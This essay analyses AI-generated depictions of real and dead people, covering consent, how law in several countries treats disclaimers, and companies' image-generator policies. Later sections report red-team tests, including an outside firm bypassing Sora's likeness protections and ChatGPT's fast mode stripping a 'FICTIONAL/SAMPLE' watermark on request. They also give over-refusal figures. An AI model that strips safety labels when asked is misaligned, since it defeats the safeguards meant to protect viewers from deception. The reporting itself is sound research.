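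In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) use invented cases to show what else could go wrong. In one, a woman uploads her dead grandmother's messages to a free service, and the chatbot later begins to recommend a food delivery company in the grandmother's voice. In another, an elderly man secretly pays for a 20-year subscription to an avatar of himself, which then sends his adult children messages they don't want. The grandmother never agreed to become a chatbot, and nobody asked the man's children whether they wanted to hear from his avatar. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want consent from both the person depicted and the people who will interact with the result.

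Their grandmother case is the clearest example here of a wrong that a disclaimer does not fix. The granddaughter already knows that her grandmother is not recommending takeaways, and she may be disgusted for exactly that reason.

### Wills, heirs and time limits

The Hollywood Reporter revealed in 2015 that Robin Williams had passed the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years after his death, until 2039. His daughter's claim about what he would want is therefore better supported than a relative's guess, although he made these arrangements long before Sora existed and may have been thinking mainly about advertisements.

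In some US states, people can use a will to pass on the right to control commercial use of their likeness. Georgia's supreme court recognised such a right in 1982, after a company sold plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr. without his heirs' permission. The heirs could stop the sales even though nobody could have mistaken a bust for King himself.

California and New York have gone further and written rules specifically for digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance. The table compares the two states' laws as amended by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025). New York's limits on residence and date of death come from its original law, which Ochoa analyses in detail in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*.

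| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose replicas | People whose name, voice or image had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died | Professional actors, singers, dancers and musicians with such value who lived in the state and died on or after 29 May 2021 |
| How long after death | 70 years | 40 years |
| Main uses that need no permission | News, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and documentary or biographical portrayals | Satire, parody, criticism, newsworthy or historical works, and showing performers as themselves (except in live music) |
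| Least a court can award | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| What a disclaimer does | Can help show that a documentary scene isn't posing as a genuine recording | No longer excuses a replica made without permission |

New York used to let film-makers cast a dead actor in a new fictional role without permission, provided the credits carried a conspicuous disclaimer that the heirs had not authorised it. The state abolished this exception on 11 December 2025. *New York State of Mind* (2026), by the law firm DWT, explains that a producer can still recreate a dead star in a film about that star's life, but now needs permission to give the star a new part, because living actors get paid for that work.

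New York and California differ on a Sora-style clip of a dead comedian telling new jokes. New York allows replicas that show performers as themselves, with "some degree" of fictionalisation. California allows this only if the depiction is documentary, historical or biographical, and a new comedy routine probably isn't. In either state the maker could argue that the clip was satire, though it doesn't criticise or mock anything if it only imitates the comedian.

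Both laws have large gaps. Federal judges applying California law have looked to the law of the place where the dead person lived. In 2002 Princess Diana's estate lost its claim against a company selling Diana dolls and plates because English law gave her heirs no such right. Marilyn Monroe's estate has no claim under New York's law because she died decades too early to be covered. Most people's faces have no commercial value, so these laws would not stop a stranger from making a griefbot of somebody's dead grandmother.

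If the dead person left no instructions, the right passes to relatives, who may not agree. For example, if a Californian singer dies without a will and leaves a husband and two daughters, the husband gets half of the right and each daughter a quarter. Granting permission takes more than half, so a hologram tour needs the approval of the husband and at least one daughter. In California, the right ends if the dead person gave it to nobody and has no surviving spouse, children, grandchildren or parents.

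The law thus gives the decision to whoever owns the right, and the owner may ignore what the dead person would have wanted. Heirs can sell the right to someone who never met the person. Heirs may also know less well than a friend or colleague what the person would have wanted, and they have their own reasons to prefer a flattering or profitable portrait. In the Pelkey and Oliver cases, the family made the depiction, so a rule requiring the family's permission would have made no difference.

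A company should give the most weight to the dead person's own recorded refusal, and should keep honoring it even if the heirs later change their minds. If there is no such record, close family are the best available judges of what a private person would have wanted. Family have a weaker claim to control depictions of someone who held power, so a dictator's children, for example, shouldn't be able to stop people from mocking him.

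Bernice King made this kind of distinction when she welcomed the pause. She said her father was a public figure but not an elected official, so his image was "not public domain", according to The Source's *OpenAI Pulls Plug On MLK Jr. Deepfakes After Request From King Family*. But her father set out to change the law and public opinion, so people have good reason to argue about him, and some will do it through satire. The better objection to the grocery store video is that it used a racist stereotype and had nothing to do with anything he said or did.

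### Where history begins

Few people would ask Napoleon's descendants for permission to make a video of him. But if a wrong to the dead is a wrong to the person who once lived, it shouldn't shrink with time. Napoleon clearly cared how people would remember him, since he spent his last years in exile dictating his own version of events.

The difference between depicting Napoleon and depicting someone who died recently must therefore lie in the harm the depiction could do. Nobody alive loved Napoleon, and he has no living children to whom strangers could send fake videos of him. Historians have argued about him for two centuries, so one more invented scene is unlikely to change his reputation much. But a fake may be all that strangers know of a person who died last year.

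The risk of deception also depends on whether the person could have been recorded on camera. Napoleon died in 1821, a few years before the oldest surviving photograph was taken, so no informed viewer can mistake a video of him for a genuine recording, however realistic it looks. King and Kennedy lived in the age of film and television, so a fake video of either can pass for archive footage, even long after everyone who knew them has died. Preventing false belief therefore requires labels on realistic depictions of anyone who lived after the camera was invented, no matter how long ago they died.

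A fixed number of years is only a rough way to spare relatives. Bernice King was five when her father died in 1968. Under a 20-year limit like Virginia's, which Ochoa mentions, control over his likeness would have ended when she was 25. Under New York's 40 years it would have ended when she was 45, and under California's 70 it would last until 2038, when she will be 75. A limit close to a lifetime makes sense if the aim is to protect people who remember the dead person. OpenAI did not define "recently", so it could have meant any of these periods.

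A ban on all realistic depictions of the dead would limit teachers, though less than it first seems, because they could still use actors, drawings and genuine recordings. They would lose projects such as *JFK Unsilenced* (2018), in which a speech technology company used recordings of 831 of Kennedy's speeches to synthesise the address he was travelling to deliver when he was shot in Dallas. The project let people hear a speech Kennedy never gave, and because he had approved the text, it didn't attribute to him any opinions he didn't hold. The makers also announced that the voice was synthetic.

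A generator can't detect whether a user is a teacher, but it can detect whether a request supplies words from a speech or letter or asks for invented ones. That distinction is more useful in a classroom than an "AI-generated" label, which, as with the Talarico video, wouldn't show pupils which of Napoleon's sentences he really wrote.

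## When does a disclaimer protect the maker in law?

A clear disclaimer can defeat legal claims that succeed only if the audience could have believed the depiction, but it usually doesn't help against a claim that the person never consented. New York no longer accepts a disclaimer as an excuse for recreating a dead actor, and lawmakers have become similarly unwilling to accept one for depictions of living people.

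### Sexual images

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on 19 May 2025, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Enacts Take It Down Act*. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online without that person's consent. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person is under 18. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult carries up to 18 months. Making a forgery and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act. The Act covers only nudity and sexual acts, so many of Grok's bikini edits would fall outside it.

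Under the Act, a depiction counts as a digital forgery only if it is indistinguishable from an authentic one "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person". The Act doesn't mention labels, so their effect is open to argument. A defendant who printed "AI-generated" across a picture could say that anyone who saw the whole picture would know it was not authentic. A prosecutor could reply that the test concerns how convincing the body and face look, regardless of any added words. The prosecutor has the stronger case if the disclaimer is only a caption, because a caption isn't part of the picture, but the answer is less clear if the disclaimer is a large mark across the image.

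This argument is weaker under the Act's rules on removal. Platforms must take down an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This duty covers any "intimate visual depiction" published without consent. The removal rules don't repeat the requirement that a forgery be indistinguishable from a real picture, so platforms seem to have no reason to leave a forgery up because it is labelled.

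The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), which the U.S. Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would settle the question for civil cases. Its definition of a forgery is much the same, but it adds that a picture counts "regardless of" any label, accompanying information or setting that suggests it is fake. The setting matters because some forums openly specialise in fakes. A user who posted there could not defend a picture by arguing that every visitor knew the site was for fakes.

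Under the bill, people could sue anyone who knowingly published a forgery of them without consent, or who asked for one and received it. They could also sue someone who only made the forgery, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored both the lack of consent and the likelihood of harm. A successful claimant could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The claimant could instead recover actual losses, including the defendant's profits.

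The bill's findings state that the harms are "not mitigated through labels". The research doesn't support a claim that broad, because a label might well have helped victims such as Taylor, whose manager thought the fake OnlyFans page was real. Even so, the legal rule is justified if labels leave much of the harm in place, as other victims' accounts suggest they do.

A defendant charged under the TAKE IT DOWN Act could argue that labels do count under it, because it lacks the sentence senators put in the newer bill to rule them out. This argument is weak, because a bill that one chamber passed in 2026 is little evidence of what Congress meant in 2025. Still, Congress could remove the doubt by adding the same sentence to the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

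The DEFIANCE Act also matters to victims because the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives them no express right to sue, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the association of US state attorneys general (NAAG). A 2022 law lets people sue over real intimate images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled. The House has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. On 17 November, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described the bill as stalled, and in early December, Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks legislators' positions, still listed it as awaiting a vote.

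England and Wales have gone further than US federal law by making creation itself a crime. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, without the adult's consent or a reasonable belief in it. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person. The offence doesn't require publication or proof that the maker wanted to humiliate anyone. Luca, who made sexual pictures of his friends for their bachelor parties in Australia, could have committed this offence in England before anyone saw the T-shirts. A label would be very unlikely to help, because the offence is complete once the image exists without the friends' consent. The law allows a defence of reasonable excuse, but it is not obvious that this would cover an image everyone knew was fake.

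In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images to the AI Act, with compliance due by 2 December. The ban also covers systems whose makers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such images. A company that labelled every picture "AI-generated" would still need those measures, so it could not lawfully label these images instead of refusing to make them.

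### When the claim depends on what people believe

Defamation law protects reputation against false statements of fact, so courts must decide what the audience would have understood. In 1992 a British tabloid, the News of the World, printed pictures that appeared to show two actors from the soap opera Neighbours, Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, having sex. The text explained that the makers of a computer game had used the actors' faces without their knowledge and put them on other people's bodies. The actors sued for libel and lost.

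The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1995 that a reasonable reader would have read enough of the article to learn that the pictures were fake. The judges accepted that some readers look only at headlines and pictures, but they judged the article by its effect on a more careful reader. The disclaimer removed liability completely, even though the pictures must have humiliated the actors. Under the newer offences, the same disclaimer would not make up for the actors' lack of consent.

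An American court was less lenient with a tabloid that printed the explanation far from the claim. A week after a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, the National Examiner ran the front-page headline "COPS THINK KATO DID IT!" about Simpson's house guest, Kato Kaelin. Readers had to turn to page 17 to learn that "it" meant perjury. In 1998 a federal appeals court allowed Kaelin's libel claim to go to a jury, because some readers could have taken the headline to mean murder and the article might not have corrected them.

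Both cases were about newspapers, whose readers had the explanation in the paper they were reading. On a social network, viewers can easily miss it. A judge who followed the House of Lords might still assume that a reasonable viewer would read it, but claimants could use the Kaelin decision to argue against that assumption.

The wording of the label matters too. "AI-generated" means that no camera took the picture, but it doesn't withdraw an accusation. If a website falsely reports a politician's arrest and illustrates the story with a labelled AI picture, the label is accurate but the story is still defamatory, because readers will assume that the arrest happened and the website had no photograph of it. A notice saying "this arrest did not happen" would protect the website much better, but only if the story didn't contradict it.

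False endorsement is a separate claim under US trademark law. It lets a celebrity sue over an advertisement that is likely to make people think the celebrity approved of the product. In 1985 a federal court in New York sided with Woody Allen against a video rental chain that had used a lookalike in an advertisement, though the judge accepted that such an advertisement could be lawful with a clear enough disclaimer. In 1988 Allen won again over a clothing shop's advertisement with the same lookalike. That advertisement carried a disclaimer, but it was in small print and was not enough to prevent confusion.

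### When the claim depends on permission

An advertiser with a large, clear disclaimer might defeat a false endorsement claim and still lose under the right of publicity. *Is This Real?* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley, describes that right as protection against the unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, likeness, voice or other identifying features. The right comes from state law and its details vary, but a claim does not generally require deception. For example, a car dealer's advertisement might show a film star at the wheel with the words "AI-generated, not endorsed by the star". The advertisement may mislead nobody, but the dealer has still used the star's fame to sell cars without paying for it.

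This claim is much less useful to someone shown in a fake news photograph or a political joke, because the maker often isn't selling anything and US courts strongly protect such material as speech. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. Senate, would cover more by giving every individual, famous or not, a right to authorise the use of digital replicas of their voice or appearance. Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public could be liable, whether or not they earned money from it. The bill does not cover replicas that stay private.

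Under the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported on 24 June, a disclaimer is no defence, whether it says that the replica is unauthorised or that AI generated it. An individual who lost in court would owe at least $5,000 for each work. An online service could owe up to $750,000 for each work if it had made no good-faith effort to meet its duties, which include removing replicas after a valid notice.

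The committee also added protection for people who depict a real person by accident. A maker would not be liable if the resemblance was "purely coincidental" and the real person either was not publicly known or had a likeness with no commercial value. Under the bill, a notice that any resemblance to real people is accidental, of the kind film-makers have long used, is not evidence of coincidence. It is unclear whether the protection would cover a generator that reproduces a face memorised from its training data, as Stable Diffusion did with people in shop photographs. The user may know nothing about the person, but the resemblance comes from the training data and so is hardly coincidental.

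Several exceptions apply whether or not the replica carries a label:

- News, public affairs and sports reports can use replicas that are relevant to their subject.
- Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody can use them if the purpose is genuine and consistent with the public interest.
- Documentaries and historical or biographical works can show people as themselves, with some fictionalisation, unless the replica gives the false impression of being an authentic recording.

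None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit depictions. As in California's law on the dead, a clear notice could help a reconstructed scene qualify for the documentary exception, but it would not excuse a replica that needed permission. Someone who posted the politician's arrest as satire would have to persuade a court that it was satire, and an "AI-generated" label is not evidence of that.

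The bill is also stricter about consent than most online services are. A living person's licence would need a signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, and could last no longer than ten years. A court would have to approve a licence for someone under 18, and the licence would end by their eighteenth birthday. Marta's permission for the penguin video would not cover an advertisement about a tram line.

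The bill would put little pressure on general image generators to refuse requests. It protects companies that only supply a tool, unless they designed it mainly to copy particular people without permission, they promoted it for that purpose, or it has little other commercial use. OpenAI or Google could therefore generate the arrest picture and leave the legal risk to the user who posted it. This protection is less certain for a company whose own account publishes the result, as Grok's did on X, though a claimant would still have to meet the bill's requirements on notice or knowledge.

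The bill is not law. The committee advanced it on 18 June, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to its Copyright Act. The amendment would let anyone object when somebody publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after the imitated person's death. Satire, parody and social criticism would stay lawful unless the imitation was misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or interests. A label would not replace consent, but it might help a satirist show that the work was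 not misinformation.

### Duties to label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes disclosure an obligation rather than a defence. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generators have had to put machine-readable marks in their output, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must also visibly disclose that the content is artificial. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

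A label satisfies only this duty and doesn't make illegal content legal. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, as Rijsbosch and colleagues describe them, cropping a picture or correcting its colours doesn't trigger the duty, but changing a face or removing an object can. A depiction of a dragon usually falls outside the definition because nothing like it could exist. AI special effects in a film may also fall outside it, since the audience doesn't expect them to be authentic.

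Under the guidelines, makers deciding whether content needs an EU label should consider the full range of people who might see it, including careless or inexperienced viewers, and not just an average viewer. The House of Lords took almost the opposite approach in the Neighbours case, so an English court may disregard such viewers when deciding whether a picture is libellous.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also point out that the guidelines don't explain how a visible disclosure affects whether something is a deepfake. On a literal reading, a clear label could stop a picture from falsely appearing authentic, so the picture would no longer be a deepfake and would no longer need the label. The sensible solution is to judge the picture as if the label were missing.

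The duty to disclose is lighter for satire and art. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A film might do this in its credits. This avoids much of the problem the judge saw in Christopher Kohls's case, where the notice California required would have filled the screen. But the work must be "evidently" satirical, so deadpan satire may not qualify.

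People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the duty to disclose. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover a large share of social media users. If Ian Weber had made the Maduro picture in September instead of January, he could have argued that he was an individual posting for his own amusement, even though millions of people saw it, but a political party that made the same picture for a campaign could not. The duty doesn't seem to apply to people who only share a deepfake either, because they haven't used an AI system to make it. The law is therefore easier to apply to organisations, which have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them, than to the anonymous accounts that spread many fakes.

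California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as Article 50, regulates the companies behind large generators, not their users. A company whose generator has more than a million monthly users must put hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio it produces, and must offer the public a free detection tool. The company must also offer users a visible label, but someone who wants to pass off a fake arrest as real can leave it out without breaking this law. From 2027, large platforms will have to tell users about any provenance data they find, which should help if the data is still in the file.

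China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require a visible label by default. A user can ask for a copy without one, but the service must first explain the user's duty to label it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels. Separate rules require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to notify the person depicted and get their consent. Chinese law thus treats labelling and consent as separate requirements, and meeting one does not excuse a failure to meet the other.

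India combined labelling with refusal in February 2026. Services there that generate realistic synthetic media must use technical measures to stop users making unlawful material, such as non-consensual intimate images and deceptive depictions of real people, and must label the rest. This comes close to a context rule for what to refuse and a label rule for everything else. The company has to decide whether a fake image of a politician being arrested is deceptive or only rude.

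### The effect of a disclaimer under each law

The table assumes a clear, visible disclaimer that stays on the content.

| Law or claim | Status in early December 2026 | Does the disclaimer protect the maker? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | In force | Unclear for a mark on the image; unlikely for a caption |
| DEFIANCE Act (US) | Passed the Senate; no House vote | No |
| Offence of creating intimate images (England and Wales) | In force | Very unlikely |
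| Ban on tools for non-consensual intimate images (EU) | Compliance due since 2 December | No |
| Defamation (US and England) | Long established | Often, if it corrects the false claim and the audience would see it |
| False endorsement (US) | Long established | Yes, if it prevents confusion |
| Right of publicity (US states) | Varies by state | Usually not |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Blocked on the Senate floor in September | No, but it may help a documentary qualify for an exception |
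| Danish right against imitations | Proposed in 2025 | Not in place of consent; it may help a satirist |
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | In force | It meets the duty to disclose, but does not make illegal content legal |
| AI Transparency Act (California) | In force | Visible label optional for users; hidden data compulsory for large generators |
| Labelling rules (China) | In force | It meets the duty to label; consent is a separate requirement |
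| Synthetic media rules (India) | In force | Only if the content is otherwise lawful |

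## What do the companies' rules say, and what do their systems do?

The law leaves companies much choice about requests such as the picture of the politician's arrest. OpenAI used to refuse to depict public figures, but it later dropped most of that restriction and published its reasons.

### From refusing names to an opt-out

In 2023 ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them to the image generator DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists removing public figures' names as one purpose of the rewriting. A request for a president in a bakery could therefore produce a picture of an anonymous old man in a bakery. In its plan for the 2024 elections, OpenAI cited DALL·E's refusal to make images of real people, "including candidates", as a protection against abuse.

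For candidates, this near-blanket refusal seems to have worked. CCDH (2024), published in March of that year, tested 40 prompts about the US presidential election on each of several image generators. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked all the requests for pictures of candidates, according to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*. But both made misleading pictures of voters and ballots, despite specific policies against election disinformation. Midjourney had such a policy too and failed in 65% of test runs. A filter can search a prompt for a candidate's name, but to block a fake picture of ballots in a dumpster, it has to detect that the scene would mislead people, which is much harder.

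In March 2025, OpenAI stopped refusing to depict adult public figures when it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT. It announced that these images would have the same safeguards as edits to uploaded photographs of people. The safeguards covered violence, hateful imagery, instructions for illegal activities and erotic content, among other things. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and adults could opt out of being depicted.

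The company said the change would make room for educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change at more length in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that staff at an AI lab shouldn't decide what other people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses that the staff never imagined. People can easily picture the worst use of a new feature, but they never see the jokes and lessons that a company's block prevented. Jang also thought it unfair to weigh a slightly better meme against a hypothetical disaster, because small everyday pleasures will always lose that comparison. The opt-out list meant that OpenAI didn't have to judge who was "important enough" to protect.

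People can use the list only if they know about it. A senator's staff will probably hear about a new image generator within days, but an actor who had a small part in a television series 20 years ago may not, even if the generator can draw her just as well. She would also have to make the same request to every other company with a generator. The opt-out also undermines one of OpenAI's reasons for the change, because the company mentioned no exception for satire. A powerful politician could presumably opt out and stop ChatGPT's users from making images that mock them.

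In OpenAI's tests from the same launch, the automatic blocks stopped 0.4% of acceptable requests on prompts meant to resemble real use, and adding the chat model's own refusals raised this to 0.7%. The increase was far larger on deliberately difficult prompts. Refusals therefore rarely hindered most users and mainly affected people whose requests looked suspicious, who probably include satirists. On the realistic prompts, they cut policy-breaking output only from 7.1% to 6.8%. These figures cover every kind of risk, and OpenAI had already dropped its ban on public figures, so they don't measure how many harmless pictures the old rule prevented.

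### OpenAI's rule in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule covers photorealistic images and voices. A use breaks it only if the person has not consented and the result could pass for real, so a disclaimer might make a difference. A user who put a large label across the arrest picture could argue that nobody would be confused. OpenAI could answer that anyone might crop the label off, and the word "could" in the rule supports that answer.

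The policies ban non-consensual intimate content whether or not it confuses anyone, so users can't defend it by pointing to a label. The DEFIANCE Act takes the same approach. A separate ban on political campaigning would stop a party from using ChatGPT to make a picture of its opponent being arrested, even if the picture were clearly labeled. It would also stop a candidate's own campaign from using it to make a flattering portrait of the candidate, even with the candidate's consent.

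OpenAI's technical documents are less permissive about labelled deepfakes. In its system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people violate its policies, and it made no exception for labelled ones. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. When it began allowing depictions of public figures in 2025, it cited the Model Spec's general aim of creative freedom rather than any rule about real people.

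OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, was stricter about photographs. It forbade users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this would stop someone from brightening a holiday photograph with a stranger in the background. The guidance also prohibited misleading people by hiding the use of AI, which would cover cropping out a label to pass a picture off as real.

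The table compares OpenAI's rules for its image generator in 2025, its video app Sora shortly before it closed, and all its products now.

| | ChatGPT images, March to July 2025 | Sora app, March 2026 | All products, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named public figures | Allowed if adult, unless they opted out | Blocked unless they had registered their likeness | No separate rule; nobody's likeness without consent if it could pass as real |
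| Uploaded photographs of other people | Editing allowed only with their explicit consent | Allowed if the user stated that they had consented | The same likeness rule applies |
| Sexual content | Erotic images and sexualised deepfakes blocked | Sexual material blocked | Non-consensual intimate content banned |
| Evidence of consent | None specified | Recorded face and voice, or the user's word for photographs | None specified |
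| Opt-out | Form for public figures | Registered people could withdraw access at any time | None mentioned |
| Labels | Signed metadata | Signed metadata on every video, visible marks on many | None mentioned |

OpenAI's current policies don't mention the opt-out, but they are general, so it may still exist. The company's approach to elections has changed more clearly. In its 2024 plan, OpenAI gave refusing to depict candidates as its example of preventing abuse. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes signed metadata and watermarks, neither of which viewers can see, as the company's way to combat misleading deepfakes.

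### Other companies' rules

Other companies have written their rules around different worries, as these examples show.

| Company | Rule | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | No impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure | December 2024 |
| xAI | No pornographic depictions of real people | January 2025 |
| xAI, for Grok's public account on X | No images of real people in revealing clothing | January 2026 |
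| Meta, for posts on Instagram and Facebook | Realistic AI images, video and audio must carry a label | December 2026 |
| Microsoft and Midjourney | Specific bans on election disinformation | In force by March 2024 |
| Civitai | No depictions of real people at all | May 2025 |

Google's rule gives a disclaimer the largest role, because someone who discloses that a video is fake has not broken it, though they may have broken another rule. xAI's older rule depended on the word "pornographic". Many of the pictures Grok made in January 2026 showed women in bikinis, and a user could argue that these weren't pornographic. The later rule addressed this by naming bikinis.

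Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and the pictures they make with them, tightened its rules two months after OpenAI loosened its own. It had allowed nonsexual depictions of real people, but in May 2025 it removed them all, along with the add-on files that teach a generator to draw a particular person. The site had just lost its card payment service. It told users that possible new payment partners required the ban, and it also cited new laws.

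Payment companies want to avoid being associated with sexualised deepfakes, and they can check compliance with a total ban much more easily than with a rule that has exceptions. They have little reason to care whether a portrait is affectionate or satirical. The ban also removed many harmless pictures, and the people who lost them were not the payment companies' customers.

Civitai had a better reason to ban all depictions of real people than OpenAI would have. OpenAI runs its generator on its own computers, so it can inspect each request and picture. Once someone has downloaded an add-on file from Civitai, they can use it at home with no filter. Civitai could enforce its old rule against sexual depictions on what people posted to the site, but not on what they made with downloaded files.

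### How companies check consent

Sora had the most demanding check. People recorded their face and voice to create a "character", then chose who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI also let them see and delete any video that included their character, even other users' unpublished drafts. They could choose stricter settings that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance.

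A recording is fairly good evidence that a person took part in registration, but it doesn't show that they agreed to a particular scene, as Marta's tram advertisement illustrates. OpenAI's drafts feature partly addressed this problem, but only if the person looked at the drafts before somebody downloaded a copy.

In its first weeks, OpenAI's Sora was supposed to show living people only if they had opted in, but users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. OpenAI then issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies about stronger protections, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

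The easiest way to check for consent is to ask the user. By March 2026, Sora let people animate photographs of friends and family after "attesting" that everyone in them had consented. This doesn't prove consent, since a jealous former boyfriend could lie. But the requirement may still deter some people who hadn't thought about consent, and it gives the company a clear reason to ban anyone who lied.

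OpenAI seems to have known that this was weak evidence of consent, and in effect it used labels and tighter restrictions to make up for it. It set stricter limits on videos made from uploaded photographs than on videos of registered characters, and it always watermarked the photograph-based videos when users shared them. On paper, OpenAI requires both consent and disclosure for voices. Its *Service terms* forbid customers to copy a person's voice with its Prompt-to-Voice tool without express consent, and require them to disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

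Software can help judge a person's age from a picture, but it can't check consent, because a face doesn't show what someone has agreed to. In 2025 OpenAI tested a classifier that sorted uploaded pictures into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and everything else. It correctly identified 97% of the pictures of children. About one in five of the pictures it classed as children showed no child, because OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children.

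YouTube checks videos after they are published. In October 2025 it began offering likeness detection to creators who earn money on the site. Creators send an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube looks for that face in other people's uploads. When it finds a match, the creator can ask YouTube to remove the video. This works whichever generator made the video, even if someone has removed every label.

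YouTube can't tell from a match whether the person agreed to the video, or even whether the video is fake, since the search can also turn up genuine clips. The creator has to look at each match, and by then other viewers may have seen the video. The search also doesn't cover other platforms or help a schoolteacher who has no channel.

### Fifteen public figures at a protest

In autumn 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, prompted six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures, including politicians and technology executives, at a protest. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that the results varied widely.

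Grok agreed to depict all fifteen people, and Meta AI refused only to depict Taylor Swift. Neither produced a recognisable picture of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York. ChatGPT depicted about half of the fifteen, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor. Gemini had been among the most restrictive systems, but after an update that October it made realistic pictures of Trump, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.

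The Sora app showed only people who had registered, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI said its two products differed because realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about likeness and deception. But Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, bypassed Sora's protections within a day of its release, using more sophisticated methods than the Tow Center's plain requests.

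The test shows that in October 2025 companies treated the same people very differently. It is less informative about deception, because politicians do attend protests and such a picture could be a lie, an illustration or harmless fun. ChatGPT's record of about half could mean that several of the fifteen had opted out or that its filters were inconsistent, and the Tow Center's results don't show which. The test is also more than a year old, so the results may have changed. Google's change that month shows how quickly that can happen.

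CJR suggests that politicians have helped to weaken the old limits. Cuomo's campaign had just released an advertisement in which an AI version of him drove a subway train and washed skyscraper windows. The more often candidates use deepfakes of themselves, the harder it becomes for a company to defend a blanket refusal. But a candidate who orders a deepfake of himself has consented to it, so Cuomo's advertisement supports requiring consent more than it supports letting anyone depict him.

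### Fake ballots and a removable mark

The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested AI tools on election disinformation between February and August 2026. Ahmed reports that every tool made something convincing and false. The images included an invented raid on people registering voters, a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and an official-looking memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. None of these scenes depends on recognising a particular person, so they are only indirect evidence about likeness and better evidence about labels.

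Testers asked ChatGPT for a fake Department of Homeland Security memo. One version declined to make it as requested, offered a copy with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark instead, and refused to remove the watermark when asked. The faster version of ChatGPT did remove it.

The slower version followed something like a label rule, since it would make the memo only with a mark on it. The faster version shows how that rule can fail inside the company's own product, before anyone opens an image editor. If a system requires a label to make a picture, it has to enforce that requirement through every later edit.

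OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the difference. OpenAI tested the generator with thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Before filtering, 22.0% of the images from the fast "instant" mode broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 6.7% from the slower "thinking" mode. OpenAI had trained the slower mode to turn a harmful request into a safe one, whereas the fast mode relied more on filters to catch bad images afterwards. With the filters on, about 99% of the results were safe in both modes.

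So the two modes can look equally safe on average but behave differently when the filters don't detect a problem. For example, a government memo contains no blood or nudity for a filter to detect. This explanation is only a guess, because Ahmed doesn't report which version of the image generator the testers used.

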